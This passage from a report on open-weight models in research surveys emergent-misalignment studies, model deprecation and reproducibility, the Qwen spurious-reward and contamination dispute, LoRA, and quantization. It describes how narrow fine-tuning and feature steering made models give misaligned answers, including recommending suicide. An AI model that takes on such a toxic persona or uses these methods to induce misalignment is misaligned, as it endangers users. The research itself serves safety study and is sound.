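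The change was also visible in the model's internals before it was visible in its answers. The team mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. With 5% incorrect examples, the toxic persona had already grown noticeably, but the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of incorrect examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

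Outsiders could not have done most of this work. The team used the activations and a version of GPT-4o that had not learned to refuse harmful requests, and they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers during reinforcement learning. Even so, they call their study a relatively easy case, because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

### How open weights let others check the explanation

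OpenAI's explanation rested on a model whose internals nobody outside the company could examine. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested the explanation on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Misaligned fine-tuning again strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and it weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

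The University of Bonn team then tried to find out where the features had come from by searching a million web documents from a public training dataset for text that activated them. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. This search needed open training data as well as open weights, and very few developers publish both.

Other groups have looked for the internal mechanisms that produce the behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Three of the five most important head positions were the same in every fine-tuned version. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

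Some of the open-weight work does not support the original account. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that much of this apparent cure depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick cure for GPT-4o, using 35 training steps with four correct examples in each. Answer length may not have affected their result, but it is an obvious thing to check.

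*An Emergent Mirage* also describes the evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment as limited, which is hard to reconcile with the shared features and attention heads that others report. The disagreement may come partly from how researchers measure misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways, so two teams that report the same rate may be studying different problems.

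### When misalignment appears during training

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest of these experiments. They fine-tuned two versions of each of 12 open-weight models, one on secure code and one on insecure code. The models ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, including one about what it would do to someone who had betrayed it, and another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 10. A model counted as emergently misaligned only if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one. This comparison separates the effect of insecure code from the damage any fine-tuning can do.

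Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run.

Because Schreiber and Goldstein controlled the training, they could also save copies of the models during it. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40 and was not yet significantly misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned.

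The researchers could not do the same with GPT-4o, because OpenAI's interface returned only the finished model. They tried to imitate checkpoints by splitting the training data into batches and fine-tuning on them in sequence, but small batches produced no measurable change and large ones skipped the moment they wanted to see. Cutting the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to 3% of its default worked better, removing 76.5% of the misalignment and keeping 97.7% of the task performance. The researchers could therefore partly remedy the misalignment through the closed interface, but they had designed the remedy from what they saw in open-weight models.

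### Seger's verdict on interpretability

In 2023, Seger and colleagues doubted that releasing the most capable models would help this kind of research much. They accepted that interpretability research needs full or nearly full access to a model, but argued that its methods were not yet "computationally doable" on the largest models, so lack of access was not what held the field back. They also noted that many safety researchers outside companies lacked the computers to run such models.

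Later work has weakened the first argument. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, published in December 2024 by McGrath, Balsam and colleagues at the company Goodfire, reports sparse autoencoders for a model with 70 billion weights. Goodfire then trained two more on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public ones for any model of that size or for a true reasoning model. The company later steered Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion weights, in the middle of its reasoning. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on models near the frontier.

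Researchers can therefore now apply interpretability methods to very large models, though it is less clear how well the methods explain them. An autoencoder can produce thousands of recognisable features and still miss the one that matters, and Wang and colleagues admit they understand only part of how their features produce behaviour. Seger and colleagues were right that the field was immature, but by 2025 that was no longer a good reason to think it could not make use of large models.

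The argument about computing power has held up better. Unlike a typical university group, Goodfire is a company with its own engineers and computing power. It acknowledges in its notes on *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, one of the R1 autoencoders, that most independent researchers would find R1 difficult to run. The company therefore also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly, which people can study without running R1.

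Published tools of this kind spare other researchers the most expensive step. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its small open-weight Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind found that autoencoders trained on a model before it learns to follow instructions also work well afterwards. Wang and colleagues cite this finding as a reason for studying GPT-4o, a large closed model, in the same way. Goodfire released similar tools for two of Meta's models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, lists recent models such as Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

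Some of these tools also weaken the case for downloading weights. McGrath and colleagues offered their Llama model, with its features, through an API, so users did not need their own copy. Goodfire could build the service without Meta's involvement because the weights were public, but a closed developer could offer the same service for its own model without releasing the weights.

### How much computing power researchers have

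Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, searched 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. They found 5,889 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products rely on. They used an AI model to extract hardware details from the papers and surveyed 229 lead authors, who answered questions about 312 papers.

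The median accepted paper used four GPUs, the chips that most researchers use to run and train models. The average was 46 because a few projects used far more. Four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold 320 gigabytes, less than half of what DeepSeek R1 needs at one byte per weight.

This figure is only a rough guide. Only 16.5% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. Among the 312 papers from the survey, the AI model found a GPU count in 116, while two human readers found counts in 172. Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the author's own answer for 140 papers, and in 46% of these the author reported more GPUs than the paper did, sometimes because the paper had left out experiments. The median also covers all work on foundation models, and interpretability may need more or fewer GPUs.

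Hao and colleagues found no strong link between a team's computing power and whether it worked in a university or a company, although companies dominated the top of the range. Besiroglu and colleagues found a fivefold gap between companies and universities in papers from 2021. The studies measured different things in different years, and both findings could be true if most academics and many company researchers use a few chips while a small number of companies use thousands.

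A shortage of chips reduces the benefit of open release, so publicly funded computing would add to the value of open weights rather than replace them. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend such funding, with priority for work on interpretability, safety and security that companies are likely to neglect. Britain and the United States have begun national programmes that provide computing power for research.

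### Whether findings hold for the strongest models

Researchers who can run only small models have to hope that larger ones work the same way. Some findings about emergent misalignment have carried over well. Features for toxic or deceptive characters appeared in GPT-4o and in all four open-weight models that Vetter studied, although the models came from different developers. The effect that Betley originally reported also appeared in the largest open-weight models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

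But Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently only in models with more than 200 billion weights, so anyone who had trained only small models on insecure code would probably have concluded that it was rare or absent. Larger models also showed it more strongly (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open-weight models, in which Dickson found misalignment rates well under 1%. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that those models had between 1 and 32 billion weights.

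Turner's result of 40% in a model with 14 billion weights seems to contradict this, but Turner's team trained the model on bad advice rather than insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained their 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, including the smallest. That is less surprising because the test included questions about safety and harm, which bad medical advice directly concerns. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful in general. The effect still grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.90.

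These correlations are based on few models. The one for code uses only 13, including GPT-4o, whose size Schreiber and Goldstein had to estimate. They acknowledge that one or two of the largest models, or differences between developers, could explain the pattern.

A finding about a model's design can also fail to hold for larger models. Earlier researchers found that, among small models, those with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the weights for each token, were less vulnerable to damage from fine-tuning. But both consistently misaligned models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study have this design.

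Even large models can differ from one another. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B early, then told them to be evil. DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for its copy trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained one. Qwen behaved almost as badly as its fully trained copy. Stopping early seems to have prevented the problem in DeepSeek but only hidden it in Qwen. Goodfire also found that steering DeepSeek R1 took new methods, because R1 behaved unlike models that do not write out their reasoning.

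None of these experiments includes today's strongest closed models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Schreiber and Goldstein could not test closed models from Anthropic or Google because neither company offered a fine-tuning API. The companies' staff could repeat the experiments on newer models, as OpenAI's staff did after Betley's discovery, but outsiders learn the results only if the company publishes them.

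Better open-weight models narrow this gap. The best are only a few months behind the best closed models on general tests, so a researcher with enough hardware can study something close to the frontier. For a researcher with only four GPUs, who cannot run the best open-weight models, the difference between those models and one that fits on the available chips may matter more than the difference between open and closed models.

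### What a research API or a place in a lab could replace

The history of emergent misalignment gives a fairly exact list of what a substitute would have to provide.

| Work | Models studied | What a developer would have to offer outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovering the effect | GPT-4o and open-weight models | Fine-tuning that accepts harmful examples |
| Finding when it appears | 12 open-weight models | Checkpoints from the fine-tuning run |
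| Finding the persona features | GPT-4o, then four open-weight models | Activations and steering, or a ready-made autoencoder |
| Reducing the change to two lists of numbers | Small open-weight models | A choice of which weights to train, and how |
| Tracing features to their sources | Four open-weight models | A search of the training data |

A research API could in principle offer all of these. Checkpoints would be among the easiest to provide, and Schreiber and Goldstein urge companies to offer them, along with automatic checks for misaligned behaviour during training. A ready-made autoencoder would also suit a cautious developer, because users could see how strong each feature was without receiving the raw activations, but they could not find anything the autoencoder had failed to learn.

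According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations on its self-serve fine-tuning platform in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they came from. After 6 January, a team like Betley's could no longer run its experiment on an OpenAI model through the platform.

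For researchers who need the weights, Seger and colleagues suggest a gated download with a unique fingerprint in each copy, which could help trace a leak. They also propose large prizes for breakthroughs in safety, including interpretability, and agreements among leading companies to devote a fixed share of profits or research hours to safety research. Prizes and funding would attract more people to the field, but those people would still need a model to work on.

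Researchers working inside a lab have the deepest access. Wang and colleagues show how much a team can learn when it has a model's internals, its training text, unreleased versions and enough computing power. Their paper also shows that a company will sometimes publish awkward facts about its own models, such as that an internal version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to people who had asked for ordinary advice. But readers cannot tell what a company's researchers found and left out, or which projects the company turned down. They also cannot examine GPT-4o's internals to check the toxic persona for themselves.

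The freedom to choose a research question without the developer's approval may be the hardest benefit of open weights to replace. If Betley's team had needed permission to train GPT-4o to write insecure code and then ask what it would do as ruler of the world, a reviewer would have had little reason to expect an interesting answer, and the company would have had some reason to worry about what the team might find. An independent committee could remove the company's conflict of interest, but it might still have rejected the project as unpromising. A programme with few places might also turn down studies such as *An Emergent Mirage*, which look for mundane explanations of a famous result.

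A better-designed programme would approve people instead of projects. It could give each vetted researcher a yearly allowance of computing power and deep access for any question within agreed safety rules. Researchers could also share the models they alter, if the developer let colleagues query those models through the same service. This would preserve much of the freedom that open weights allow, but only for the researchers admitted and only while the developer kept the programme running.

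Open release does not leave researchers completely free to set their own agenda either, because they study what companies choose to publish. Besiroglu and colleagues report that after Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers about it and its relatives at the NeurIPS conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the total. A company that publishes one model and withholds another can draw a field towards the first, but it cannot decide what researchers ask about the model once they have it.

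## Reproducing results obtained with language models

Scientists check a published result by repeating the experiment. If the experiment used a language model, they need the same model, because another one may answer the same prompts differently. This applies even to studies that use only prompts and answers. If a political scientist has a model sort thousands of speeches by topic, anyone who checks the sorting years later needs the same model. They can run it themselves if its weights are open and someone has kept a copy, but if the model is closed, they depend on the provider to keep running it unchanged.

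### How a closed model changes or disappears

A provider can change the model behind a name without telling its customers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which models had to decide whether a number was prime. Between the March and June 2023 versions, the scores of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60%. A provider can also change the hidden instructions or filters around a model without changing the model itself.

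Dated versions are meant to prevent unexpected changes, so a researcher who requests "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" should get the same model every time. OpenAI says of such versions that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) quote this promise in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, but note that nobody has yet shown how well it holds in practice.

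Even a fixed version lasts only until the provider withdraws it. The provider first announces a shutdown date, a step known as deprecation, and after that date requests to the model fail. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, collected these dates from the providers' own documentation. The amount of notice has varied enormously:

| Model | Announcement | Shutdown | Notice |
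| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI code-davinci-002 | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 3 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 days |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 14 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 91 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 days |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
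| GPT-4, first version | 13 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 1,017 days |

Peer review can easily take longer than two months, so a model may be gone by the time a reviewer asks for one more experiment. Some models are also available only briefly. The GPT-4.5 preview was available for four and a half months and Claude Sonnet 4 for thirteen. Providers' notice periods don't help when someone else cuts off access. Dong and colleagues mention that the American government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026.

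### How many papers rely on withdrawn models

Dong and colleagues measured the damage in research on language technology. They took the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, as it stood on 24 June 2026, and extracted the text of 74,029 papers from 2018 onwards. They gave each paper, without its reference list, to the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. They asked it to list every model the researchers had run, leaving out those the paper only cited, and to support each entry with a quotation containing the model's name. The team then used fixed rules to sort the names into types and matched the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with their shutdown dates.

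The team checked 425 of the extracted entries against the 100 papers they came from and found 94.6% accurate. This figure measures how often a listed model belongs on the list, but is less informative about models that Gemma missed. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, repeated the extraction on every paper and agreed with Gemma 96.7% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.93).

| Papers that used | Number | Share |
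| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one closed model from the three companies | 20,575 | 100% |
| At least one that its provider had deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one that its provider had shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Only closed models that their providers had shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The 71.6% includes models that were still running in June 2026 but had a shutdown date. The 34.3% includes many papers that compared several models, only one or two of which are no longer available. The last row is the most serious because nobody can rerun any of the closed-model experiments in those 1,348 papers through an official service.

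The number of papers relying on a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Much of that rise probably came on 22 April 2026, when OpenAI announced that it planned to shut down several popular versions on 23 October, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the first GPT-4o. The share of papers relying on a model that has been shut down is therefore probably well above 34.3% by now.

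Dong and colleagues call their counts lower bounds. They left out closed models from smaller providers, and nearly three in ten mentions of closed models were too vague to match with any dated version, often because the paper just said "ChatGPT". But one of their assumptions could push the counts up. Only 14% of mentions gave an exact version. When a paper named only a family, such as "GPT-4", the team applied the family's retirement date, reasoning that providers usually withdraw whole families together. In their own table, however, the first version of GPT-4o has a shutdown date and two later versions do not.

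### What happened when a team reran published studies

A missing model stops anyone from repeating an experiment, but it does not show that the result was wrong. To find out how well such results hold up, Angermeir and colleagues reviewed 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024, all reporting experiments on language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. The code worked for only five of the 18. The team repeated each of those experiments up to 30 times, or until they had spent about 500 dollars.

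The team partly reproduced two of the five studies but could not fully reproduce any. Dong and colleagues cite this as a failure to reproduce any of 85 studies, which makes it sound as if the team had rerun all 85.

One of the five studies reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other programming languages. In the reruns, the figure was between 45.6% and 55.3%. The paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose the one from June 2023. The difference could come from that choice, a later change to the service, or some detail missing from the code.

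In another case the conclusion changed. The original study found that adding certain information to a prompt helped models summarise code. Most of its experiments used code-davinci-002, which was no longer available. When the team reran the remaining experiments on GPT-3.5, the added information still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries of Python and PHP code worse.

A third study was easier to reproduce. About two thirds of its results fell within the range of the reruns, but some of those ranges were very wide. With the same model and settings, one measure of accuracy varied from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, because the model picks its words partly at random. The original researchers had run their experiment only twice. Even with the same weights, a number reported from so few runs would not have been reliable.

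The failures had many causes. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to use. Among the 18 that looked complete, missing files and conflicts between software versions each affected six, while faulty code and deprecated models each affected five. Open weights alone would therefore have made only a few of these studies reproducible. But deprecation is the one problem that researchers cannot fix afterwards. They can supply a missing script if someone asks for it (Angermeir and colleagues deliberately did not ask), but have no way to restore a withdrawn model such as code-davinci-002.

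### Are scientists switching to open weights?

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles from all fields for the names of language models. He trained classifiers to separate models that researchers used as an instrument or object of study from those they only mentioned or used to polish their writing. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

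He treated papers that used one family of models separately from those that used several. Papers that use several often compare models, so they routinely include both open and closed ones, while researchers using a single family had to choose between the two. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of single-family papers used an open-weight family, and 87.2% of papers with several families included at least one open-weight family.

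Most of the recent growth came from Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for half of the open-weight choices in single-family papers in 2026, and all Chinese families, including Qwen, accounted for about 60%. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% of single-family papers in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026.

After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin found that 37.1% of papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Other open-weight models were used in 15.0% of the first group and 18.5% of the second. If researchers at Chinese institutions chose open weights mainly because they valued openness, they should also have used non-Chinese open-weight models more than other researchers did. Dunivin concludes that the rise of open weights does not reflect a general turn towards open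 science.

The data support that conclusion, but they do not show what did motivate people. Dunivin says he cannot separate the effects of price, performance, language, access and institutional support. Gaps in the records add to the uncertainty, since he could find an author's country for only about 40% of the single-family Qwen papers from 2026, which is where the growth was.

A researcher's reasons for choosing a model may not matter much for reproducibility. Someone who picked an open-weight Qwen model because it was cheap has still used a model that others can keep. It matters more whether the paper identifies the model. Some versions of Qwen are closed, and Dong and colleagues found that 19% of mentions of open-weight models did not even give the model's size, which a reader needs to download the right file.

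Open weights do not seem to keep scientists using a model for longer, either. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) followed 62 models through the papers that used them and measured how long each model's use stayed above half its peak. This period was 23% shorter for each later year of release. After accounting for release year, she found no clear difference between open and closed models. Open weights do, however, let scientists go back to a model after its use has declined.

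### What a valid conclusion requires

Michaelov and colleagues argue that losing access to old versions is only one of three problems with closed models. The second is that a customer tests a whole product, which may do well at arithmetic because of a hidden calculator and not the language model. The third is that some questions can't be answered well from a model's text alone. For example, to find out whether a model has learned a rule of grammar, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and to the same sentence with one mistake. Asking the model which sentence is correct would also measure how well it answers questions about language.

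How much these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants to conclude:

| Conclusion | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some system can do this task | Yes | Yes |
| This model does the task this well | Only if the version stays fixed and available | Yes |
| This model does it better than that one | Only if researchers can also separate each model from the product around it | Yes |
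| The model behaves this way for this reason, judging by its outputs | Only if the provider also supplies information such as probabilities | Yes |
| The model behaves this way for this reason, judging by its internals | No | Sometimes, though training data or code may also be necessary |

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use open-weight models whenever they can. Their case is stronger for claims about models in general than for studies of the products people use. They accept that a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot gives the public dangerous medical advice has to test that chatbot, with its hidden instructions in place.

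The same weights can give different outputs on different chips, with different software, or after someone has compressed them to save memory. Researchers therefore have to record these details in a paper as well as the model's name.

### The dispute over Qwen's gains in mathematics

A dispute that began in 2025 shows what researchers can and cannot do with weights. It concerns a common way to improve a model's mathematics. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program checks them against the answer key and rewards the correct ones. Training then makes answers like those more likely.

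In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models with random rewards instead of rewarding correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model, still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a test of 500 math problems. Correct rewards had raised its score by 29.1 points, so most of the improvement seemed to have little to do with learning which answers were right. Random rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

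One explanation is that the training strengthened a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code, although nothing runs it. Shao and colleagues found this in 65% of its answers before the training and in over 90% afterwards. The later, published version of *Spurious Rewards* explains that random rewards could have this effect because the training method limits how far each step can change the model, and that limit tends to favour whatever the model was already likely to do.

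A month after the first version, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*: the test had leaked into Qwen's training data. They gave each model the first 60% of a question and let it continue.

| Result with 60% of the question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500: completed the question word for word | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gave the right answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
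| A newer test: completed the question word for word | 0% | 0% |
| A newer test: gave the right answer | 2% | 1% |

The first two rows are hard to explain unless Qwen had seen the questions before. Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems and repeated the training on those. Correct rewards produced steady gains, but random ones did not. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had mainly helped Qwen recall memorised answers.

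The leak is well established, but the experiment with new problems is weaker evidence that it caused the gains. The new problems are long sums with awkward fractions, while MATH-500 contains word problems and puzzles. Writing code that never runs might help with the puzzles but not with the sums. The gains would then vanish on the new problems even if that habit had produced them.

Part of the gain may also have come from the model getting used to the question format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much lower when they put questions in its official chat format, which the base model had not learned to use. Other papers had a similar problem. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a team that re-examined seven papers reporting gains from reinforcement learning and found that the papers had substantially understated how well the models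 did beforehand.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorisation as the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training questions from sources missing from the published list of Qwen2.5-Math's training data, and treats those questions as free of leaks. But one of those sources is the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math could complete 42% of a set of 83 AMC problems word for word. The AMC questions in the two studies may differ, but the published list is clearly not a safe guide to what the model was trained on. Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and still described the cause of the Qwen results as an open question.

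Because the weights were open, a second team could within weeks train the same model, test it for leaks and challenge the first team's explanation. But that team had to infer from the model's behaviour what Alibaba could have found by searching the training data.

### Models released with their training data

A few developers publish their training data, training code and checkpoints along with the weights. Michaelov and colleagues name three such model families: Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI; OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI; and SmolLM, from Hugging Face. A researcher who suspects that test questions leaked into the training data of one of these models can search the data for them. Pythia also has versions trained from different random starting points, which help researchers distinguish a consistent effect of the data from a chance result of one training run.

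OLMo has already helped researchers study the puzzle of random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training two OLMo 2 checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. One changed more than the other, so the effect depends on what a model has already learned. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens, leaving only an instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning. Training on these prompts with random rewards raised one checkpoint's accuracy on real questions from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The same training without the instruction did not have this effect.

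The training material in that experiment contained no questions to memorise, which supports the idea that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These results do not prove that the same thing happened in Shao's experiment, where Qwen could also draw on leaked answers.

Fully open models can't always stand in for other models. Shao and colleagues first noticed the effect because it was strong in Qwen and mostly absent in OLMo 2. Someone who studied only fully open models might never have found it. Researchers therefore need both widely used models like Qwen and models like OLMo, in which they can trace a cause.

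### Fixed versions, notice and archives

A closed provider could supply much of what a scientist needs to repeat an experiment. Michaelov and colleagues say it would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and give users reason to trust that nothing had changed. They knew of no provider that did all of this.

Fixed model versions are already common and cost researchers nothing to use. When they fail to make results reproducible, it is mostly because researchers don't report which version they used, as the figure of 14% shows. Journals could correct this by rejecting papers that don't state the version.

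Longer notice before a model is shut down would help people finish work in progress. Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro's shutdown date on the day it released the model, sixteen months ahead, so a researcher could plan a study around it. But a reader who doubts the result after the shutdown can't rerun the study on that model, however long the notice was.

To prepare for losing access to a model, Dong and colleagues recommend that researchers save every prompt and answer, or name an open-weight substitute and report how it performed on the same task. Saved answers let others check the analysis but not try different prompts, which is often the most useful test. Wu and colleagues, for example, found the leak by cutting the questions short.

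Researchers can use a model to answer new questions only if somebody keeps it. In its November 2025 *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation*, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. This guards against permanent loss but does not give outsiders a right to use the models after they are retired.

Companies retire models partly because keeping many models running is expensive. Storing them is cheap by comparison, since a single large hard drive can hold a trillion one-byte weights and costly accelerators are needed only while a model is running. A provider could therefore load each retired model for one week a year and run all the experiments researchers had submitted since the last run. That would take about 2% of the machine time needed to keep the model running all year. Researchers would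 wait months for their results, which is tolerable for checking a published paper but not for exploratory work.

If the provider reran the studies itself, it would be checking claims about its own product, some of them unflattering. An independent archive, such as a national laboratory or a university consortium, could hold the weights under contract instead. The provider would also have to hand over the filters, hidden instructions and software that ran with the model. On the day of release, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that the archive could later prove it had the right model. The archive would need good security, and it would have to accept new prompts as well as the original ones. For studies like Shao's, it would also have to let researchers train the model with their own rewards.

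With such an archive, researchers could reproduce nearly all work that relies on prompts and answers. It might also preserve models more reliably than open release, which doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep the files. Most of the websites that store open-weight models belong to companies, as Stoltz and colleagues point out, and a company can delete files or close. They suggest Zenodo, a non-profit repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, as one alternative. A researcher who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company also depends on that company to keep offering it, unless someone has saved the file and has the machines to run it.

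Developers could also publish a model's weights when they retire it. By then, the best open-weight models have usually overtaken it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 after thirteen months, and most estimates put open-weight models no more than about half that time behind closed ones. Publishing the weights would therefore add little to what people can already do with downloaded models. But it might reveal design secrets that the developer still uses, and attackers could search the old model for weaknesses that its successors share. A developer worried about these risks could give the weights to an archive first and publish them some years later.

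## Adapting released models and building better ones

Many people download a model in order to change it, perhaps so that it writes better Basque or runs on a laptop. Seger and colleagues distinguish integration progress, the discovery of new uses for a model, from capability progress, the development of more powerful models. In 2023 they judged that open release helps integration progress more, because few outsiders have the money, data and staff to train a leading model.

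### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so most people who adapt models train a small addition instead. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. It leaves each original table of weights *W* untouched and adds the product of two thin tables:

*W′ = W + BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. A *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and an *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns have 65,536 entries in total. Their product is the same size as *W*, but training sets only 0.4% as many numbers. The number 8 is the rank of the change. Each row of *A* picks out one pattern in the model's activations, and the matching column of *B* sets how the model responds to it, so a rank of 8 allows eight such adjustments per table. Turner's team used the same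 method with a rank of 1 when they made a model misaligned with two lists of numbers.

Training all of this table would take about 268 megabytes, at 16 bytes for each weight in training. With LoRA, the frozen table takes about 34 megabytes at two bytes per weight, and *B* and *A* add about 1 megabyte more. The user can also store *B* and *A* in a small separate file, with one file for legal letters and another for medical notes.

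Seger and colleagues credit open-source communities with this method, but the Microsoft team developed it and tested it on several models, including GPT-3, which is closed. The method also suits closed providers, which can keep a single copy of a model loaded and add each customer's *B* and *A* when that customer sends a request.

Eight adjustments per table are often enough to change a model's tone or teach it a format. They may be too few to teach it a lot of new knowledge, so people who teach a model a new language often train all the weights.

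### Making a model fit a smaller machine

People who run models at home usually compress them first by storing each weight less precisely. A common scheme splits the weights into blocks of 32, with one scale per block. It divides each weight by its block's scale and rounds the result to a whole number from −8 to 7, which takes half a byte. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and used as 0.2.

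A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. This scheme reduces that to about 15 gigabytes, including the scales, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. Willison (2026) wrote in November about running Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model of that size, on his laptop.

The rounding errors from compressing a model can together make it worse, and someone has to measure by how much. The developer of a closed model could compress it just as well, but customers would gain little from the smaller file because they can't download it.

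### Why people run models themselves

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to sort the posts into topics. One researcher then read and coded roughly 130 heavily discussed posts, along with their comments.

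Forum members wanted control over the model and their data. One complained that unannounced changes to an API had broken their work. Another used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' information on a local machine. Members also liked to experiment without worrying about usage fees. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest API. Many wanted models without the developer's restrictions, for uses from horror stories to erotic role-play.

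The main deterrents were difficulty of use and lower quality. Members described scattered software and complicated installation, which one called "a usability nightmare". They found that closed models generally performed better and handled more languages. Running a model at home was not always cheaper either. One member calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it cost less than using OpenAI's models.

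The study describes enthusiasts' motives but not how common each one is. Lee and colleagues chose posts with many comments, which favours subjects people argue about. The posts end in January 2025, so the complaints about quality concern much weaker models than today's.

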